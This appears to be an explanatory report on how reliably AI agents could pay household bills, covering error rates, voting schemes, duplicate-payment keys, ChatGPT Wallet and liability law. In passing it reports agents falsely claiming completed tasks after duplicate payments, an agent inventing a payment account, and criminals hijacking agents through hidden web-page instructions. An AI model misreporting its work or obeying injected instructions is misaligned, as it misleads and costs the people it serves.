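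Estimates for very simple tasks are less precise. People often cite a rate between one slip in 200 and one in 100, and METR uses the lower figure for its 99.5% ceiling on reliability. Per payment, that range would mean 15 to 30 errors in ten years. If the rate applies to each step instead, and a payment has ten steps, one slip in 200 means that 4.9% of payments contain a slip, or 147 in ten years. Nobody who pays bills gets nearly that many wrong, so people must either correct most of their slips or make fewer of them.

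How carefully someone works matters at least as much. HEART, a 1986 method that safety engineers use to estimate human error, assigns a 2% error rate to a routine task that someone does quickly and with little skill. It assigns 0.04% to a familiar task done by a trained, motivated person who has time to correct mistakes. Over 3,000 payments, the first rate would produce about 60 errors and the second about one.

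### How often people pay late

Late payments are probably much more common than wrong ones. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that card companies charged more than $14 billion in late fees in 2022, when a typical fee was $32. That works out at about 440 million late payments. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so the average household paid a card bill late more than three times that year. An agent with a 0.1% error rate would make about that many errors of all kinds in a decade.

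Comparing an agent's error rate with people's late-payment rate makes the agent look better than it should, because many people pay late when they don't have the money, and an agent can't fix that. In the Federal Reserve's household surveys, roughly one adult in six reports not paying every bill in full in the previous month. The average late-payment rate also combines people who never pay late with others who do so most months.

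But forgetting seems to explain part of it. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, Sumit Agarwal, John Driscoll, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson studied four million monthly card statements. People who had paid a fee one month were about 40% less likely to pay one the next month. If they had simply been short of money, a fee should have made another one more likely. This effect shrank by 10% or more a month, so roughly half or more of it was gone after six months. An AI agent can remember the due date without having recently paid a $32 fee.

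### What the agent would replace

A careful person who saves payees, pays on time and types each amount twice would mistype about 0.14% of amounts. That is about four errors in 3,000 payments, and the person would catch some of them. An agent would need an error rate of around 0.1% to do better. An agent that gets 1% of payments wrong would make 30 errors, so this person should keep paying the bills themselves.

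Someone who forgets a card bill three times a year could reasonably accept the 1% agent. Over a decade, they would go from 30 late card payments to 30 errors across all their payments, and they would no longer have to make the payments themselves. But whether the agent is the better choice depends on which errors it makes. Thirty late fees at $32 cost $960, and a single rent payment sent to a stranger could cost more than that.

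Automatic payments, which need no AI, are the hardest alternative for an AI agent to improve on. With a standing order, the bank sends a fixed amount to the same account every month. With a direct debit, the company collects whatever the customer owes. Nobody has to reread an invoice or choose the payee again, so very little can go wrong after the first payment. The main risks are an empty account, changed details, and a mistake by the company. A standing order keeps paying last year's rent after the landlord raises it, and a direct debit takes the wrong amount if the water company misreads the meter.

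Most households could use both automatic payments and an agent. If 20 of the 25 payees are on automatic payments, the agent handles the other five and makes about 600 payments in ten years instead of 3,000. At a 0.1% error rate, the household should expect 0.6 errors from the agent and has a 55% chance of none. For a 90% chance of none, the agent can average at most one error in 5,700 payments, compared with one in 28,500 if it makes all the payments.

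The remaining five payees, however, are the difficult ones. The electricity company and the landlord will be on automatic payments, leaving the agent with the clinic, the plumber and the school that changes its fees every term. An agent that gets 0.1% of all bills wrong might well get 1% of these wrong, which would be six errors. Automatic payments remove the easy bills that lower the agent's average error rate, but the household also needed an agent least for those bills.

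### Three very large mistakes

Banks have made enormous payment errors using ordinary software and human approval. On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It instead sent them almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Staff had to set three fields in the payment software to keep the loan's principal inside the bank, but they set only one. Three people approved the payment, all believing that one field was enough.

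Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million. A federal court ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it because Revlon owed them the money. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, which allowed Citibank to recover the rest more than two years after the payment.

On Christmas Day 2021, Santander UK mistakenly repeated about 75,000 payments from 2,000 business customers, sending out an extra £130 million of its own money. Some people received their wages twice. The bank blamed a scheduling fault, which it said it had fixed, but it didn't say how long it took to notice the error. The money had gone to accounts at many other banks, and Santander had to ask those banks to help get it back from customers who might already have spent it. Santander didn't say at the time how much it had recovered.

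In the largest of the three errors, in April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. An employee using a backup screen didn't delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field, and a second employee approved the entry. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the entry went through. Citigroup reversed it several hours later, and no money left the bank. The newspaper also reported that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before.

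### Why error rates didn't reveal them

An error rate counts every wrong payment equally, whatever its size. Britain's two main systems for bank transfers carried roughly ten billion payments in 2021, so Santander's 75,000 duplicates would have raised the national error rate by less than one in 100,000. The Revlon transfer would have been even harder to notice in an error rate, because it was one faulty instruction among all those the bank carried out that year. Citigroup's $81 trillion credit was nearly as large as the total value of ACH payments in 2025, but it would count as one error, or as none if only errors that caused losses were counted.

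Suppose a bank makes an error costing $100 on average in one payment in 1,000, and an error costing $500 million in one payment in a billion. The ordinary errors cost it 10 cents per payment, and the rare ones cost 50 cents. If the bank tests a million payments, it will find about 1,000 ordinary errors and has a 99.9% chance of finding none of the expensive kind. It would estimate its error rate accurately, but would probably put its average loss at about 10 cents per payment instead of 60.

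Weighting errors by value wouldn't have helped before the event, because the sample would still have contained no such failure. The people who approved the Revlon transfer could have found the problem by asking what would happen if they had misunderstood the three fields. Testing the Citigroup screen with a forgotten zero would have exposed its fault too. Both faults rarely led to a bad payment, but they were easy to reproduce once someone knew where to look.

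A household's large payments are just as rare. A household might send a house deposit once in ten years, among thousands of payments of $68 or $418. An agent that sent the deposit to the wrong account but made every other payment correctly would still have a success rate of 99.97%.

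## Voting, checking and undoing: how errors are kept from becoming losses

A payment error costs a household money only if the payment goes through and the money isn't recovered. Several copies of an agent can vote on what to do, ordinary software can block payments that look wrong, and banks or payees can return money. These safeguards reduce losses without requiring a better model, but they work much better on some errors than on others.

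### A million steps without an error

The best evidence that errors don't have to accumulate comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model made more than a million correct moves in a row in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

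The system, called MAKER, splits the puzzle into single moves. For each move, the model receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position. It isn't given the rest of the history, so thousands of earlier moves can't distract it.

MAKER then asks for the same move several times, until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

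1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

To finish s steps without an error, the right answer has to win s times. Setting the probability of that equal to a target t and solving for k gives the required margin, rounded up to a whole number:

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p).

If a model gets 0.1% of moves wrong, a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle requires a margin of at least 2.4 votes, so k is rounded up to 3. With a margin of 2, about one move in a million would still be wrong, or roughly one in the whole puzzle. With a margin of 3, it would be about one in a billion. Because each extra vote in the margin cuts errors about a thousandfold, the margin only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. The total cost grows in proportion to s × ln(s), slightly faster than the number of steps.

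MAKER also discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). About 10% of replies longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but if the model made an error on a move once, it was likely to make an error on that move again. Discarding these replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

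With a margin of 3, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, solved the puzzle without an error. One move took 18 rounds of voting, but most took three. The researchers estimated that, even with the extra votes, the small model was thousands of dollars cheaper than the other commercial models they considered.

If household payments were like this puzzle, voting would nearly eliminate errors. An agent that gets 0.1% of steps wrong would make about 30 errors in the household's 30,000 steps. Voting with a margin of 2 would reduce that to an average of 0.03. Even an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong would have a 97% chance of an error-free decade with a margin of 3, at about three times the cost of running it once.

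The household's agent wouldn't have to vote on every step either. In MAKER's formulas, the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps between votes, because long sequences of actions rarely match exactly. But a payment has only ten steps, so for an agent with a 1% error rate per step, voting once per payment costs only about 9% more than voting on each step. Voting once per 1,000 steps costs more than 10,000 times as much. The copies of the agent would have to propose payments without sending them, or voting would cause duplicate payments.

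### Why an invoice is harder than a puzzle

Every position in the Towers of Hanoi has one right next move, and the model's instructions contain everything needed to find it. Copying an account number from a bill is similar, because the right number is printed on the bill. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether a model could carry out a known strategy, and left harder judgements mostly for future work.

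When an agent has to decide whether an invoice is genuine, the deciding fact, such as whether the plumber ever came, may not be in any document it can read. Paying, waiting and asking someone may all be reasonable. If the invoice is forged, the forger will have tried to make it look genuine.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. If a forged invoice convinces the model 60% of the time, a vote with a margin of 3 approves it 77% of the time, and a larger margin raises that rate. Voting can therefore help a great deal when an agent gets a random 1% of payments wrong, but it doesn't help when the agent always fails on the same 1%. τ-bench found that agents' failures cluster in particular tasks, so a household's agent probably falls between these two cases.

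Errors weren't completely independent even in the puzzle. In Meyerson and colleagues' full run, when they counted the long and badly formatted replies, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than the one or two times expected by chance. In a preliminary test, they had run GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times. But if the error rate was about 0.1%, each run had only around ten errors, so this could have happened even if a quarter of the errors were shared.

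### Do different models make different mistakes?

Suppose three agents each get 1% of payments wrong, the household goes with the majority, and any two wrong votes agree. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ of cases, or about 0.03%. Voting can't remove errors that all three agents share.

| Share of each agent's errors that all three make together | Error rate after voting | Wrong payments in 3,000 |
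|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.12% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 0.51% | 15 |
| 80% | 0.80% | 24 |

One agent alone would make 30 errors. To cut that to three errors, the agents can share no more than about 7% of their errors. Requiring all three agents to agree doesn't catch shared errors, because all three make the same mistake.

Leading models often make the same mistakes, so using models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

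Under a standard formula, n voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

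Kohli's test probably exaggerates the problem for payments. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. The amount due on an electricity bill is much less ambiguous.

Other measurements vary a lot. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42 when they judged other models' answers. A correlation of that size would leave about 13 wrong payments in the three-agent example. The correlation between a leading model and one with freely downloadable weights was 0.07, but the downloadable models were less accurate. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although several other models were strongly correlated with one another. A company could look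 for two accurate models that fail in different cases, but it would have to test them on payments.

Asking the same model several times is usually worse than asking different models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested numerical estimates, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from two different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried giving each attempt at a maths question a different strategy, such as working backwards, but this didn't solve the problem of correlated errors.

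Correlations between pairs of models can also make a large panel look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no vote can produce the right answer if every model is wrong. All 67 models in his study failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations, though the 5.2% is imprecise because it represents only 17 problems. Even when some models are right, the majority may be wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

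Voting can help even when errors are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 versions of a program, all written by coding agents from one specification, on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

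One very bad program caused more than half of the failures of single programs, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. Most of the remaining failures came from a geometry mistake that many programs shared. They used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

For a household, voting should work well against slips such as a misread digit, but much less well against misunderstandings. The four models in *Bank-World* would probably have voted for the fee mistake, since most of their attempts contained it.

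### Making sure a bill is paid once

Duplicates have a better remedy. Each request carries an identifying key that stays the same on every retry, so the receiver can discard copies without making a judgment. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how much this helps in 25,930 runs with nine models. The agents charged customers, sent emails and did other office tasks in simulated services while Li introduced network faults.

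When a request succeeded but the confirmation was lost, leading models usually checked before trying again, and duplicated the action only 0.5% of the time. When the first request was still being processed, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action 56% of the time. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%. In that case the agent saw only a normal confirmation, so it had no reason to check.

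When Li made every service accept keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys in 98% of runs without extra instruction. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. Software around the model could prevent both mistakes by attaching the key itself.

Waiting before checking is a partial substitute. When requests took 90 seconds to go through, waiting two minutes gave the right result 99% of the time. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result only 84% of the time. A household's agent can often wait longer than an hour, since a bill due next week can be left until tomorrow.

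Li caused these faults on purpose, and they are much rarer in ordinary use. If one payment in 1,000 is still being processed when the agent gives up on it, and the agent duplicates 56% of those, the household should expect 1.7 duplicates in ten years. These duplicates alone would equal more than half of the three errors expected at 99.9% reliability. Services that take card payments often accept keys, but an agent that fills in a bank's web form may have no way to send one.

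*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents, mostly small models, succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. On tasks they could do normally, they succeeded only 46.7% of the time when the confirmation was lost. Keys raised that rate from 65% to 100% on a wire transfer and from 40% to 100% on a subscription renewal.

Two newer commercial models did even worse than the small ones under simple retrying, at about 21%. Li's duplicate rate for the same kind of fault was only 0.5%, probably because Li's agents could check before resending, whereas in this part of *UndoBench* software resent any request that returned an error. When Li added automatic retries of this kind, the share of runs with exactly the right result fell from 72% to 50%. A company that builds a payment agent should therefore turn off automatic retries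 for any payment that doesn't carry a key.

Keys don't help if a task stops halfway through. Sah and colleagues interrupted four non-payment tasks after some of the changes had taken effect. Neither simple retrying nor keys recovered any runs, while checking before retrying recovered 26%. An agent that moves money out of savings and then fails to pay the rent would have a similar problem, because it would have to work out which steps had been completed.

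Each key also has to correspond to a single debt. Sah and colleagues generated each key from the task and the details of the request, so two identical requests within a task got the same key. If two children each owe $40 for the same school trip, such a system could treat the second payment as a duplicate and block it. A key based on the invoice number would avoid this, but the agent could still pay a plumber twice if the plumber's office sent a second invoice, with a new number, for the same job.

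### Limits, past bills and time to object

Other safeguards compare a payment with what the household normally expects. The table gives examples, modeled on a personal budget, that a bank or payment company could implement without a language model.

| Error | What could stop it | What could get the money back | The version most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee | A list of approved accounts; a check that name and number match | The recipient's bank, if the money is still there | A forged invoice in the name of a real supplier |
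| Wrong amount | A limit for each payee; comparison with past bills | A refund or a credit on the next bill | A $78 bill paid as $87 |
| Duplicate | A request key; a list of paid invoices | A refund or a credit on the next bill | A second invoice for the same job |
| Late payment | A payment date several days before the deadline | A waived late fee | A bill that arrives after its due date |
| Missed payment | A list of the bills that should arrive | Paying late, if the payee still accepts it | A yearly insurance premium whose notice never came |

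Limits work best if they are specific to each payee. A general limit of $1,000 would not stop the $60 water payment that goes to a stranger's account every month. But a $100 limit for the water company would have blocked the second payment in the earlier example, when the agent tried to send $120 to clear the arrears. The household would have lost $60 and found out in April.

Tighter rules also stop more correct payments. Suppose a comparison with past bills holds back 2% of correct payments, perhaps because heating costs more in January. Over ten years, that is 60 false alarms. If the agent makes only three errors, at least 95% of the alarms will be false, and whoever reviews them may start approving payments without checking them.

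Delaying settlement by a day or two gives someone time to object before a payment becomes final. The delay helps only if new information arrives in that time or somebody looks at what is already there. Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely use such information. In 31% of the 95 failed runs they studied, an agent, a tool or another check flagged that something was wrong, but no response fully corrected the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the error. For example, an agent might respond to a reminder from the water company by paying again, using the same wrong account number.

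The study also assessed which safeguards could have caught each error. A separate judge that read the evidence the agent had ignored could have caught 74% of them, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits could have caught 67%. Checking the agent's beliefs against the outside world could have caught 43%, and recording the source of every stored fact 38%. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the agent would have followed the same bad plan again.

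These percentages are a language model's estimates from the records, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. The tasks were mostly research questions and programming, with no payments. But recording sources seems particularly useful for account numbers. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent gave customers a Venmo account that it had made up, which it couldn't have done if it had needed a source for the account. A second model judging the payment would also be more useful if it read the bank statement and last year's bill, because two models that read the same forged invoice may both accept it.

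Adding a safeguard can also make an agent less careful. Li tested software that told agents it would check for an existing payment before any retry. With this software, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help in 3% of the runs where a request was still being processed, down from 12%. Its duplicate rate in those runs rose from 50% to 71%, because the software couldn't detect unfinished requests either.

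### The errors that remain

Let p be the per-payment error rate, d the share of errors that checks catch before the money moves, and r the share of the remaining errors that someone puts right afterwards. The residual error rate is then

p(1 − d)(1 − r).

If an agent gets 0.1% of payments wrong, checks catch 80% of the errors, and the household recovers the money from half of the rest, the residual error rate is 0.01%. Over 3,000 payments, that is 0.3 uncorrected errors instead of three. For an agent that gets 1% wrong to reach a residual rate of 0.0035%, checks would have to catch about 94% of the errors and the household would have to recover the money from about 94% of the rest.

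Errors that look plausible are the least likely to be caught before payment or reversed afterwards. Paying $870 instead of $87 is likely to exceed a limit, and if it doesn't, someone will probably notice the missing money. Paying $87 instead of $78 passes the same checks and looks normal on a bank statement. A forged invoice from a familiar company can have the right logo, a typical amount and a believable due date, so the household has no reason to ask for the money back after paying it.

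The agent's own report is unlikely to reveal the problem. In 90% of Li's runs with duplicates, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more likely a stranger is to have spent the money, or a deadline for returning the payment to have passed.

Average values of d and r can therefore be misleading. Suppose an agent makes 30 errors in ten years, of which 27 are obvious and three are plausible. Checks catch 95% of the obvious errors, and the household recovers the money from 95% of the obvious errors that checks miss. For plausible errors, both rates are 20%. Each rate averages 87.5% over all 30 errors, and using those averages in the formula gives 0.5 uncorrected errors. The true number is 2.0, because most of the errors that get past the checks are plausible ones, which are harder to recover from. The household recovers the money from only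 47% of all the errors that checks miss.

Plausible errors account for 1.92 of the 1.99 uncorrected errors. Catching every obvious error would therefore remove only the other 0.07, while catching 60% of the plausible errors instead of 20% would cut the total to about 1.0.

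## ChatGPT Wallet and who pays when an agent gets it wrong

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent buy things with its user's card. The launch made it a practical question who bears the loss when checks fail and the money isn't recovered. For now, the user has to approve every purchase, and OpenAI's terms make the user responsible for what the agent buys.

### How ChatGPT Wallet works

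OpenAI built Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it is at first available only to US ChatGPT Pro subscribers, through the company's personal agents, called dots. Users must also be at least 18 and have an eligible US card.

The user adds a card once. When a dot prepares a purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) explains that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details, and that each approval creates a record of what the user authorised.

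The token mainly protects against theft, because an agent that never has the real card number can't give it to a fake shop. It doesn't help if the agent chooses the wrong thing to buy. At this stage, the only protection against that is the user's approval. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases entirely in future, within "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods" set in advance.

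Wallet could handle only some of a household's bills. It pays by card, so it can't pay a landlord who accepts only bank transfers. Some companies also block agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, lists Amazon, United Airlines, Schwab and JPMorgan among them, and adds that fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases. The user can retry a declined order for shoes the next day, but an insurance premium declined on its due date could become a missed payment.

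Users keep their card's dispute rights, for example when an item is defective, and shops handle returns. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) tell users to set appropriate limits, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. These terms don't promise a refund if the agent makes a mistake, though separate Wallet terms also apply.

OpenAI's general terms also cap what it could owe a user. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the limit as the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the past 12 months. For someone who pays $200 a month, the cap is $2,400. That would cover most duplicate bills but not a house deposit, and the user would first have to show that OpenAI was liable. Some countries restrict clauses like this in consumer contracts.

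### The checkout that OpenAI shelved

Wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at payments. The first, Instant Checkout, launched in autumn 2025 and let people buy without leaving the chat. TechRadar's *You can now buy things through ChatGPT with a single click* reports that it started with single items from Etsy sellers in the US, with Shopify's merchants to follow. OpenAI then changed course, and by March 2026 it had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products instead, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

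OpenAI said that the first version of Instant Checkout hadn't been flexible enough, and let merchants use their own checkouts. Walmart had found that shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase in the chat as when they clicked through to its website. These were problems with selling, so they are little evidence of how often agents make payment errors. But they may partly explain why OpenAI wants agents using Wallet to pay in a way that businesses can accept with their existing systems.

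### Paying without fresh approval

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, announced in September 2025, already allows for payments that nobody approves at the time. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user wants. If the user is present, they sign the final basket. If not, they sign an instruction in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent can buy once the conditions are met. A household could in principle sign a mandate to pay the water company up to $100 a month. AP2 is a shared standard, so whether an agent can do this in practice depends on the companies that adopt it.

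Visa and Mastercard announced their own programmes, Intelligent Commerce and Agent Pay, in April 2025. Both give agents payment tokens and are designed to let users set limits beforehand, though an app can still ask for approval each time. Accounts differ on whether Visa's link with ChatGPT requires this approval. The American Bazaar reports that the chatbot can shop and complete transactions on its own, while Beeble, a company blog, says the user has to tap a button to confirm.

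Spending limits are already in use elsewhere. ConductAtlas describes a virtual card number that agents connected through ChatGPT or Claude can use to make purchases, with a default cap of $100 a month per provider. That keeps losses small, but the cap is too low to pay an average bill of $418.

### What 3,000 approvals would catch

Approving all 3,000 payments at 30 seconds each would take the household 25 hours over ten years. If the agent is right 99.9% of the time, only about three of those payments would be wrong.

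People are bad at spotting rare things. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wrong payments would be ten times rarer than the tools in the 1% case.

Some of those misses came from answering too quickly. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could go back and correct their last answer, so it may help to give users a few minutes to cancel an approval. But in later experiments with harder images, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

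Trusting the computer also causes errors, even among experts. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Reading a mammogram is much harder than comparing a total with a bill, so a household should do better if it opens the bill. The Wallet approval screen shows the items, total and card, so a user can catch an $870 payment for an $87 bill, but a duplicate payment looks the same as a correct one.

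A missed payment never appears on the screen, and people may also become less likely to notice it themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Those without a computer aid responded to 97% of the relevant events. Those with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid did not flag them, although the gauges were still in front of the students.

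Suppose one of the household's three errors is a missed payment and the other two appear on the approval screen. If the person catches 70% of the errors shown there, approval prevents 1.4 errors in ten years, or one for every 18 hours of checking. With an agent that gets 1% of payments wrong, the same effort would prevent 14 errors. Approval is therefore most worthwhile for agents that aren't very reliable, and people will be more tempted to stop checking as the agent improves.

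A household could instead approve only unusual payments. Over the decade, the earlier examples had 45 new or changed payee accounts and 60 false alarms from comparing amounts with past bills. The household would review about 105 payments, fewer than one a month. Errors would make up a larger share of these, which should make them easier to notice. A forged or mistaken bill for a typical amount from a familiar payee would still go through.

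Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that people won't keep approving every purchase, and shouldn't, because an agent that always asks is only a faster checkout button. That is fair for buying a pair of shoes but seems less so for paying bills, where much of the work is noticing that a bill has arrived and finding the right account, and approving the result takes seconds.

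Approval also has a legal effect. A record of it can help a user prove that a shop charged more than the approved amount, but also makes it harder for the user to claim that they never authorised the purchase.

### Errors and unauthorised transfers in US law

The main US rule for payments from bank accounts is Regulation E, which implements a 1978 law. It covers debit cards and most electronic transfers, and requires banks to investigate certain errors, including unauthorised transfers, incorrect transfers and the bank's own bookkeeping mistakes. The customer must report an error within 60 days of the bank sending the first statement that shows it. The bank then usually has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money, with longer limits for some payments.

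A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. If a customer reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft, they lose at most $50. After that they can lose up to $500, and if they miss the 60-day deadline, they can lose everything taken between that deadline and the day they tell the bank.

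But if a customer gives someone a card, password or other means of access, a transfer that person makes generally doesn't count as unauthorised. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. The customer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

An AI agent may fall under the same exception. Regulation E refers to a "person", which includes companies but not software. A bank could argue that the customer made the transfer, using the agent as a tool, or that the customer gave access to the company behind the agent. Under either argument, the customer pays. The customer's best reply may be that they never gave general access. In Wallet, for instance, the agent gets a token only after the user approves a specific purchase, so the user arguably never authorized a charge for anything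 else. It is unclear how a court would decide this.

It is also unclear who pays if a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. If a criminal tricks a customer into revealing a password and uses it to make a transfer, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau treats the transfer as unauthorised. If the criminal hijacks an agent instead, the customer can argue that the criminal started the transfer, and the bank can argue that the customer's agent did.

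Credit cards offer more protection than debit cards. Under Regulation Z, a customer can dispute an incorrect amount or goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed, and liability for unauthorised use is at most $50. The customer again has 60 days from the statement to raise a dispute, and the card issuer must normally resolve it within two billing cycles, and never later than 90 days. Regulation E gives debit card customers no equivalent right when goods are defective, though the card networks' own rules may help. Panellists discussed this difference at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

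### Britain and the European Union

British banks must refund unauthorised payments if the customer reports them promptly and within 13 months. The customer usually loses at most £35. The EU's rules are similar, with a €50 limit. A bank isn't liable for sending money to a wrong account number that the customer supplied, but it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

The longer deadline could matter a lot for a repeating error. Suppose the agent starts sending the water payment to the wrong account in mid-March, and the bank sends a statement on 1 April. The US deadline for the March payment is 31 May, and by then the agent has made three wrong payments. If the household has a 25% chance of noticing after each one, it has a 42% chance of missing the deadline. With a 13-month deadline, the chance is about 2%. The longer deadline doesn't help if the bank decides that the agent's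 mistake isn't the kind of error it has to correct.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. This would normally cover a person who paid a forged plumber's invoice. The rule wasn't written with AI agents in mind, and if the agent paid the invoice without the person seeing it, the bank might argue that nobody deceived the customer.

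### Four errors

The table gives the likely outcome when the agent makes the mistake and the bank or card company does what the agent asked.

| Error | US bank transfer | US credit card | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payee: the agent enters a stranger's account number | The household loses the money unless the stranger or the stranger's bank returns it | Seldom arises, because cards pay merchants | The household bears the loss, but its bank must try to recover the money |
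| Duplicate: the agent pays the plumber twice for one job | The household has to ask the plumber for a refund | The household can also dispute the second charge, since there was no second job | By bank transfer, the household has to ask the plumber |
| Wrong amount: the agent pays 870 instead of 87 | The household has to ask the company for a refund or credit | The household can also try to dispute the excess | By bank transfer, the household has to ask the company |
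| Authorised and delivered, but not what the user wanted | The household depends on the shop's returns policy | Usually the same | The household can return most goods bought online within 14 days |

The result changes if the payee made the mistake. If the agent approves an $87 charge and the electricity company takes $870, the household has a strong claim under both US regulations. In Britain, customers who agreed to a payment without knowing the exact amount can also ask for a refund within eight weeks if the company took more than they could reasonably have expected. That right might become more useful if people start approving payments months in advance.

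If an agent pays the wrong payee, a US household may argue that the payment was an "incorrect" transfer, which Regulation E lists as an error. Banks generally take "incorrect" to mean that the bank departed from its instructions, so a bank that sent $60 where the agent told it to would probably reject the claim. Regulation E doesn't define "incorrect" precisely enough to rule out the household's reading.

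Wagman gives an example of the fourth error. Someone asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so no merchant has clearly done anything wrong. The 14-day right to cancel wouldn't help in Britain or the EU either, because it excludes flights and hotel bookings for particular dates. The only party left to claim from is the company that provided the agent, but its terms make the user responsible.

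### Should the agent's provider pay?

A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman, who founded an AI company, wants the industry to decide in advance who pays, perhaps by asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. She doesn't name one party that should always pay. She points to the introduction of chip cards, when the card industry shifted certain fraud losses to whichever party hadn't adopted the chip. This gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade.

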